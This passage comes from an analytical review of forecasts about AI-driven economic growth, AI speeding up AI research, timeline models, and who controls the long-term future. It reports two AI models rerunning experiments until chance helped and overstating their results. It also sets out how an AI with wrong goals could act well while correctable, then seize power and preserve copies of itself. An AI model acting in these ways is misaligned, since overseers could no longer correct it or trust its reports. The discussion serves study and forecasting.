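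(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinite free software would raise output by about 2% if σ, the elasticity of substitution, were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. The formula then gives a gain of only 19% if σ is 0.3 and 50% if it is 0.5. If σ is 0.75, output more than triples.

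The assumption that nothing else changed has a large effect on these results, because it means the displaced office workers add nothing to the remaining tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses almost the same model but lets labour and other inputs move to those tasks. Under its formula, the 19% gain becomes 78%. That figure assumes a former accountant is as good at nursing or wiring as at accounting, so the true gain is probably somewhere between the two. In the paper's own example, where humans keep 10% of the tasks and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold if inputs can move and tenfold if they cannot.

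Constraints other than human tasks can also be weak links. The Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that AI cannot create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and political systems may be slow to adapt.

### How growth could become explosive

The argument for explosive growth depends on the effects of reinvesting an economy's output. In a standard growth model, output depends on technology and on inputs such as machines and labour. Investment can add machines and pay for research, but it cannot quickly increase the number of people.

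Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. The exponent is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. Suppose the economy doubles both its machines and its research. If human labour stays fixed and machines have an exponent of 0.3, a common value, output rises by a factor of 2^0.3 × 2^0.32, or about 1.5. Because output less than doubles, growth cannot keep accelerating. If machines can do all the work, their exponent could be as high as 1, and output would rise by a factor of 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. Because output more than doubles, each doubling makes the next one faster. Growth accelerates in this way when the machine exponent is above 0.68, the value at which the two exponents sum to 1.

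Davidson argues that a similar process drove growth for most of the last 10,000 years. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The process stopped when richer families began to have fewer children, and AI workers could restart it.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30% a year without any new technology, if AI workers were cheap enough. They calculate from estimates of the brain's computing power and the price of chips that the hardware and electricity for one AI worker would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested 20% of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. But the estimate of the brain's computing power could easily be ten times too low. An AI worker would then cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest all of its output to grow that fast. Chip prices halve roughly every two and a half years,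 which would offset the tenfold increase in less than a decade. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

They give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, and report that Davidson gave 30%, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. Jones and Tonetti list other work that derives explosive growth in similar ways, including a 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh and a 2025 paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. An earlier review by Trammell and Korinek found models with outcomes ranging from a moderate acceleration to infinite output in finite time.

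### How quickly the weak links could disappear

Full automation would remove the human weak links. Jones and Tonetti accept this, and their model can produce explosive growth, but they expect it to take a long time. They simulate two rates of progress. In one, machines continue to improve about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American business since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

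Jones and Tonetti simulated growth under three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do all of them, the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, or humans always keep 3%. At the historical rate, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, after which growth explodes in the first case, climbs towards 19% a year in the second and falls to 0.5% in the third.

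At the computer industry's rate, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need humans. Infinite income shows that the model omits physical limits and is not a literal forecast. In an updated simulation that Jones presented in May 2026, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

These dates depend on a weak measurement of how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in various years. They call this measurement "heroic" and describe the paper as preliminary. When they halve the estimated rate of automation, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The evidence that tasks are complements is much stronger than the evidence about how fast AI will take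 them over.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply on the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts the model but disputes the dates. It predicts robots that can do general human labour by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. After that, it argues, the elasticity between human and machine tasks will hardly matter, because the remaining weak links will be things like energy. It also objects that the data on past automation end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. Its date for robots relies on extending trends in software benchmarks to physical work, which is a large step. But the post correctly identifies the source of much of the disagreement about growth by 2040, which is when robots will be able to do ordinary physical jobs.

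In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) likewise attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to weak links. Experts surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) expected growth of only around 4% even if AI progress was rapid.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) lets users test such assumptions. It is an integrated assessment model, the kind economists use to connect climate change with the economy. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which allow AI to do more tasks. This raises output, which pays for further investment. Users can change how strongly AI and human work complement each other, how costly it is to expand capital quickly, and whether displaced workers all move to other tasks or all leave the labour force. They can also add a fixed resource such as land.

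The model can help users find out which assumptions matter, but not whether those assumptions are true. Its set of tasks is fixed, and it does not distinguish manual from cognitive work in setting which tasks are hard to automate. Users therefore cannot directly test what would happen if software improved quickly and robots slowly, the case over which Jones and Tonetti disagree with their critic.

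### Physical and regulatory limits

The fact that no economy could grow by 30% a year for thousands of years does not rule out a few decades of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar power as people now use, and that towns and cities cover about 1.5% of habitable land. Even with no gains in efficiency, output could therefore grow nearly a hundredfold before land ran out, which would take less than 18 years at 30% a year.

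The speed of construction may be a tighter limit. China's economy sustained growth of about 10% a year while catching up with richer countries, and reached about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require double that peak. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is feasible because AI would help build factories, though this would require robots that work well outside the laboratory.

Governments could also restrict AI, for example by limiting large training runs or requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. This would deliberately create weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would last, given the money and military power at stake. They point out that England banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers frequently got both out between the 1780s and the 1840s, by which time the government had given up. The analogy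 is imperfect because England was trying to keep a technology from its rivals while using it at home, whereas a government that restricted AI would lose the benefits itself. Such a restriction might be harder to sustain, but it would not depend on catching smugglers at the border.

Unreliable AI would have much the same effect as regulation. If humans had to keep a quarter of all tasks because nobody could trust AI with them, and σ were a third, automating the rest would raise output about eightfold. Growth would average less than 30% a year if this took more than eight years. Slow progress could also prevent explosive growth: even a ten-thousandfold increase in output averages only 12% a year if it takes 80 years. However, growth would probably be uneven, because when tasks are complements, automating the last few removes the final bottlenecks and brings the largest gains.

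Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of these obstacles unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. Several depend on the same elasticity, so if it is lower than expected, those obstacles would become more serious together. Erdil and Besiroglu also caution against high confidence in their overall odds, because they apply the models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

### Wages and labour's share of income

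All of these models predict that AI will raise productivity, although none includes a war or a catastrophe caused by AI. The size of the increase and the effects on workers depend heavily on the model.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, analyses an economy in which AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production and science are likely examples of the former, and live entertainment of the latter. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside it. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

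Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power that would be needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit. Before advanced AI, machines and people each make the other more productive. In this equation their contributions simply add up, so human labour no longer limits growth.

A worker's wage then equals the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. Wages stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as Q grows. Yet total wages never fall below their level before AI. Restrepo reasons that a group of workers could always set up an AI-free zone and produce what they did before, so employers must pay them at least as much. This argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for scarce land or energy. Even if total wages don't fall, people in particular occupations could lose a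 great deal.

Restrepo concludes that there will be no "singularity", meaning infinite growth, because he assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate. Growth could still be explosive by the usual definition of 30% a year. When AI also does scientific research, output in his model grows faster than computing power. With Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, computing power would need to grow by only about 23% a year for output to grow by 30%.

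Labour's share is even more uncertain in Jones and Tonetti's model, where it depends on what happens to the last few tasks.

| Model | Work left to humans | Labour's long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | Nothing essential to growth | Falls towards 0% |
| Jones and Tonetti | None | 0% |
| Jones and Tonetti | A share that shrinks towards zero | About 63% |
| Jones and Tonetti | 3% of tasks, permanently | Rises towards 100% |

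A similar pattern could apply within occupations. Jones notes that radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and automating it can make the others more valuable. Jones expects Uber drivers' pay to fall, however, because AI could do their whole job.

In all of these models the machines are property, and the income they earn goes to their owners. *GATE* even assumes a benevolent planner who invests on everyone's behalf. None of the models includes AI systems that pursue their own goals, so they cannot be used to forecast whether humans will remain in control. They do suggest one way that most people could lose influence even if AI systems remained obedient. Restrepo observes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse,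 whereas in his model of the future it would hardly be affected.

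## Models of AI speeding up AI research

Jones and Tonetti's growth forecasts depend heavily on how fast machines improve, which they extrapolate from the past. That pace could change if AI systems took over AI research. Each improvement would then help find the next one, and progress could accelerate even without additional researchers or computer chips. But improvements also get harder to find as developers use up the easy ones, which could slow progress.

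### How r works

Software efficiency is how much AI capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. In models of this process, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles.

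Suppose that AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research per month. But to double efficiency once, cumulative research input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Since the research also goes twice as fast, each doubling takes

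2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First two doublings together | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 28.5 months | 13 months | 148 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 12 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 months | 11 months | 38 months |

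After two doublings of software efficiency, the three paths are within about two months of one another. After ten doublings, when software is about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, the slowest path is nine years behind the fastest.

At r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 55 months. Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so the formula must break down before then. Experiments take time no matter how clever their designer is, and r should fall as the remaining improvements run out. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that an acceleration can sustain itself for a while and then stop.

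The starting pace matters too. If automation raised research effort tenfold overnight, every doubling in the table would take a tenth as long. Even at r = 0.8, software would improve a thousandfold in about 15 months, although each doubling would be slower than the last. An r below 1 therefore rules out a runaway acceleration, but not a short burst of very fast progress.

There is little good evidence about the value of r. Erdil and Besiroglu give a figure of 0.32 for technology across the whole economy, far below 1, but software may be different. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) report that an earlier analysis by Erdil and colleagues found that r could be above 1, though the evidence was imperfect and varied by context. AI companies expanded their staff and computing power together over the past decade, so it is hard to tell how much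 each contributed to progress.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If millions of AI researchers had to share the same chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu model this with the equation

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and F is the research effort that comes from combining computing power K with labour L, human or AI. The exponent φ captures how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve, λ allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel, and θ is a constant. In this notation, r is λ/(1 − φ).

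The value of r needed for explosive growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can largely make up for a shortage of chips, and r only has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1 and the two inputs are equally important, r has to exceed 2. If it is below 1, research effort has an upper limit however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then become explosive only if φ were above 1, in which case a fixed team of humans could have produced explosive growth without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

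They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over that period relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by spending a larger share of their research budgets on computing, then computing and labour are substitutes. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, easily high enough for labour to replace chips.

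The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, rather than just raw computing power. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even as chips became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

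Neither figure is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had no direct data on how much computing power went into research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption could badly distort the second estimate, because it fixes the number of large experiments a company can run. If the first version were correct, adding the size of the largest models to the equation should not have changed the elasticity, but the elasticity changed enormously.

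The two versions differ in structure, so more years of spending data would narrow each estimate but might not show whether small experiments can replace large ones. Giving researchers different computing budgets and comparing what they discover would test this more directly.

### Research tasks that still need people

Human labour can be a bottleneck as well. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and humans must do the rest, then even with unlimited computing power, research capacity cannot exceed

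L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is now the amount of human labour and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, assumed to be below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) proves this limit, which has the same form as Erdil and Besiroglu's result for the whole economy.

If σ is 0.5, automating half of all research tasks could increase research capacity at most fourfold. The limit rises to 100-fold at 90% automation and 10,000-fold at 99%. If σ is 0.3, those last two limits fall to about 27-fold and 720-fold. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on whether the forecaster expects humans to keep 10% of the tasks or 1%.

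Cunningham and colleagues combine several bottlenecks in one framework. Better software makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems improve software faster. The strength of this loop is the product of its two links. For example, if a 1% gain in software efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.9%, the loop's strength is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Past improvements can also make the next ones easier or harder to find, which adds a direct effect. If that effect is 0.4, the total is 1.12. Progress accelerates by itself when the total is above 1, because the rate of improvement then grows faster than the software does. If a shortage of chips, data or human judgement cut the second link from 0.9 to 0.5, the total would be 0.8 and progress would slow unless other inputs grew.

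Full automation of AI research would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, contrary to what the mathematician I. J. Good assumed in 1965. Even if humans contributed nothing further, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could be too weak to cause one.

To estimate how strong this feedback is now, Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using AI engineers' reports about their own work, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents and is rising. They call the calculation rough, and self-reported productivity is weak evidence for it. The data also predate the most detailed study of an AI company so far.

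### Evidence from inside an AI company

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying AI research at Anthropic, with access to performance data for unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. However, in METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

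Estimates of the acceleration depend on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI may improve fastest.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the released models are consistent with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. A one-off jump and a continuing acceleration have very different implications for 2030, and for a while only people inside Anthropic could tell which was happening.

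Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Progress comes from both better software and more computing power, so software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Software research needs both labour and computing power. If the two are equally important and their elasticity of substitution is 1, effective labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find and estimates, with great uncertainty, a gain of about ten times, while Anthropic's staff report about twelve.

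The match is encouraging, but the squaring comes from the assumed elasticity. If the elasticity were 0.5, with labour and computing still equally important, even unlimited labour could at most double the pace of software research. A speed-up of two to three times would therefore be evidence against such a strict computing bottleneck, at least so far, but a smaller speed-up, which is well within METR's uncertainty, would not be.

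Faster progress does not show that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research can sustain itself. Evidence for that would be progress that kept accelerating while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed constant, but Anthropic has been increasing both. METR made a narrower claim, that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Other measures of output are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

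### Can AI do open-ended research?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which Epoch AI published in October, reports early results from an experiment on whether AI systems can make a research discovery on their own. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. The standard for comparison was a method people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

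GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and overstated the results in their reports. Researchers would have to check all such work carefully, which reduces the time AI saves them.

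Newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training did better but did not fully match it. The models had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one. The test covered only one discovery, and a model that fails to reproduce it might still make others.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies. AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers and completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the results. The post argues that most benchmarks of AI research miss this weakness because they use narrow, easily verified tasks.

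These failures are compatible with METR's findings. A company can do research much faster if AI writes its code and runs its experiments while people choose the questions and check the answers. In the formula for human bottlenecks, automating 80% of tasks can increase research capacity up to 25-fold when σ is 0.5. The experiments are evidence that people still do some essential tasks, but they give little reason to doubt that AI has sped up the others.

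Better measurements of the remaining tasks would help forecasters more than another estimate of the overall speed-up. Epoch AI has made a first attempt with a list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each with a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Sarma and colleagues consider the acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains, and suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of that research.

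Many sceptics already accept the direction of change. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sympathises with them but observes that their strongest arguments concern how fast and how far AI will improve itself. The answer to whether AI speeds up AI research is now nearly robust to the choice of model, but the answer to whether that speed-up will feed on itself still depends on the model used.

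### The AI 2027 timelines model

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. They considered that the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. Alongside the scenario, they published a timelines model that estimated when AI would match the best human programmers. One of its methods extended the trend in METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI systems can complete.

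The model gave substantial weight to a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. Such a curve reaches infinity in ten times the time the first doubling took. It has the same shape as the earlier formula with r at about 1.18, but here the shape was assumed directly, and the effect of AI speeding up research was added separately.

This assumption strongly affects the result. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and the goal is a time horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Starting from one hour, an exponential trend gets there in 44 months and the accelerating curve in 32. Starting from one second, which is 3,600 times shorter, the exponential trend takes 115 months, but the accelerating curve takes 52, only about 20 months longer than before.

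The pseudonymous writer Titotal made this criticism in 2025, and also objected that the authors had given little theoretical or empirical support for the curve, which largely determines the forecast when current capabilities barely affect it. The authors accepted some corrections but defended faster-than-exponential growth. They reasoned that an AI system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. This is a good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point if AI ever becomes that capable, but it does not show when the bend begins or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before.

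Williams cites METR figures in which the time horizon has doubled every three to four months since 2024, about twice as fast as its average since 2019. This speedup fits either an accelerating curve or a single switch from one exponential trend to a steeper one.

The authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, later replaced the model with one that explicitly represents the research feedback. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that disagreement about the shape of the time-horizon trend could still lead to "vastly different predictions". They were also unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough to fully automate coding. They therefore added other methods, and their favourite extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

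Their forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario described, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then changed their forecasts sharply because of METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they estimated from the study that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given an effect that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.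 They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
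| Trend in the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on recent data from the same company. The last method also selects the few model runs that matched an event to which the model had given less than a 4% chance. The model's structure may be wrong, and selecting runs does not correct it. The forecast is also sensitive to the selection criteria, and becomes later if the runs must also show an AI speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the model's error but reached no strong conclusion.

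Lifland and colleagues' date for a superhuman AI researcher does not depend much on the feedback loop, because the straight-line trend points to 2027 even if automation brings no further acceleration. Later progress depends far more on r and on the computing bottleneck. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. A forecaster with a lower estimate of r, even one who doubts that it is above 1, could accept their date for the superhuman researcher and expect the automation of white-collar work years later.

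## Theoretical arguments about who controls the far future

Who ends up in control depends partly on where AI progress happens, not just on how fast it is. A government might dominate the world if rapid progress happened only in its country, but five countries progressing equally fast might go on competing as before. Theorists of long-term control ask what could keep a civilisation on one course for centuries, and who or what would choose that course. They rely mostly on historical analogies and reasoning about incentives.

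### How humans could stay in control

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can control the major features of its world. Either a world government or an AI system with these powers would be a singleton. Humans would therefore remain in control only if they set the agency's goals and those goals lasted.

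No past government has made its goals last indefinitely. Rulers die, their successors disagree with them, and later generations reinterpret what they wrote. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI could remove these obstacles. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. In his summary, a country, company or alliance that dominates the world wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, gives it authority over military and police robots, and has it watch for anyone building disloyal ones. It stores copies of the original AGI in many places so that no single attack can destroy them all. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that their goals have not drifted. MacAskill compares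 this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

Two rival countries could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way, without a world government. Each would need to verify that all of the other's military and police AI systems were loyal to the treaty.

Lock-in usually means a state in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues instead define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain date if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, a locked-in world can keep changing. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes dominant after superintelligence is created. The winner's government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but which country won could still affect how good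 the future is.

MacAskill argues that the future could become stable even though history has been in constant flux, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. He expects the main causes of past upheaval to weaken because leaders could live indefinitely, technology could reach its limits, and a dominant power would have no foreign rivals. This shows that permanent stability is possible, but not that it is likely. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he listed it among his argument's weakest points and called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". A perfectly preserved constitution could also come to mean something its drafters never intended, once the world no longer resembled the one they wrote it for.

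### How AI systems could take control

All of this assumes that developers can give an AGI the goals they intend. If they cannot, AI could end up controlling the future. A system with almost any long-range goal can pursue it better if it keeps running and gains money, computing power and influence. A system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to behave well while its developers could still correct it, and to seize power once they could not.

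For this to happen, AI systems must plan over long periods rather than just finish the tasks people give them, and their developers must fail to notice the wrong goals in time. The systems must also be able to overpower everyone else, either because one of them is far ahead or because several cooperate. Assadi notes that a sudden acceleration in growth might let one government conquer the world, or might instead empower an AI system acting against its creators' wishes.

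After a takeover, an AI system could use the same methods of lock-in as a human government. It could store copies of itself and check its successors against the original. Lasting human control and lasting AI control therefore depend on much the same technology. Human control also requires that humans can reliably set AI systems' goals by the time they build one capable of taking over. If AI systems could not keep their own goals stable either, a takeover might lead to competition among their descendants instead of lasting control.

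### How competition could decide the outcome

Natural selection can happen without genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for it: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems could meet all three. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers abandon the versions that perform badly. If AI systems that wait for human approval lose business to systems that don't, the systems that don't wait will spread, even if every customer would prefer that all systems waited.

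Small advantages are enough if they last. Suppose that 99% of the world's wealth belongs to groups that spend some of their income on things they value, and that their wealth grows by 2% a year. The other 1% belongs to groups that reinvest everything and grow by 3%. With continuous growth, the ratio of the spenders' wealth to the reinvestors' after t years is

99 × e^(−0.01t)

The spenders and the reinvestors own equal amounts after about 460 years. After 1,000 years the spenders own less than half a percent of the total. If the gap in growth were a tenth as large, the same change would take ten times as long, which is still short for a civilisation that might last millions of years. The calculation assumes that the gap persists and that nobody intervenes. A tax on the reinvestors could close the gap, but only if they had no untaxed territory to move to.

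Assadi describes two versions of this process from earlier writers. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that uncoordinated settlers in space would gradually adapt to settle as efficiently as possible, because any who used resources for something other than making more settlers would lose ground to the rest. Several other works, including Bostrom's 2004 paper on the future of human evolution, discuss digital minds that compete for jobs. Such minds could copy and modify themselves easily, so they might quickly evolve to focus better, enjoy work more or fear failure more. In an extreme case that Bostrom suggested later, they would stop being conscious because consciousness did not help them compete.

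Competition could have permanent effects in two ways. If technology eventually stopped improving, the practices that were most competitive then could remain dominant indefinitely. Competition could also change what the dominant actors want. Even if their descendants later stopped competing and chose a future together, they would do so with values that competition had altered.

Selection among AI systems need not resemble natural selection, because people decide which systems to copy, much as farmers chose which cattle to breed for tameness. But buyers can select only for what they can observe, so a system that only seems honest will sell as well as one that is. People would also have less influence if AI systems came to design and choose their own successors.

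### Why gradual disempowerment is hard to classify

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe gradual disempowerment, a future that lies between AI control and an evolutionary future. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. Once machines could do the work better, institutions would have less reason to look after people, and decision-makers who resisted would lose out to those who did not. *Position*, the version of their argument for a 2025 machine learning conference, adds that pressure on one part of society spreads to the others. Their scenario does not require any AI system to plan a takeover. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz similarly expects those who cede more control to AI to win at every level.

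Gradual loss of control is hard to classify. The taxonomy in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as unintentional, with many agents and no single defining event, but lists the responsible entity only as "variable". The correct label depends on details that this description leaves open. If the AI systems that run institutions pursue goals that nobody gave them, the result is AI control. If the systems do what their institutions ask, but competition forces those institutions in a direction almost nobody wants, the result is an evolutionary future. If a few owners and officials can still direct the systems, the result is a human-controlled future in which most humans have no say.

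In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on AI systems with the wrong goals or end with a small group of humans in power. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still receive income from capital and could have AI systems invest it for them. Governments could also tax AI systems' earnings. Heads of government and of AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by AI systems with the right goals is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

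This is a good argument that the owners of AI would not lose their power just because wages disappeared. It is less convincing about whether ownership would keep them in control. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and formal authority can outlast real power. British laws still need the monarch's assent, for example, but the monarch no longer decides their content. A leader who understood the danger of handing decisions to AI might also accept it if a rival who handed over more would otherwise win within the year.

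Davidson also describes a stronger version of the story, in which about twenty leading AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs and hundreds of others adapt their models. People who give AI systems more freedom get ahead, and they adopt beliefs that justify giving that freedom. They come to accept AI systems that pursue pointless projects of their own, and avoid systems that would warn them about the consequences. Those who object keep a shrinking share of the wealth. This future has features of both AI control and competition, and Davidson finds it more plausible than he expected.

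The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of this kind leave out resistance. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, as if people would not organise against their own decline. Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect as well as on what has happened, just as depositors who fear a bank's collapse can cause it by withdrawing their money. The prospect of losing power could therefore cause major conflict before AI systems were capable of taking it, and events could take a different course or reverse. This is a serious omission in any forecast of smooth decline. However, resistance in one country might not change the long-run outcome if its rivals went ahead, and it could drive the country's leaders to rely on AI systems to stay in power.

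### Assadi's argument

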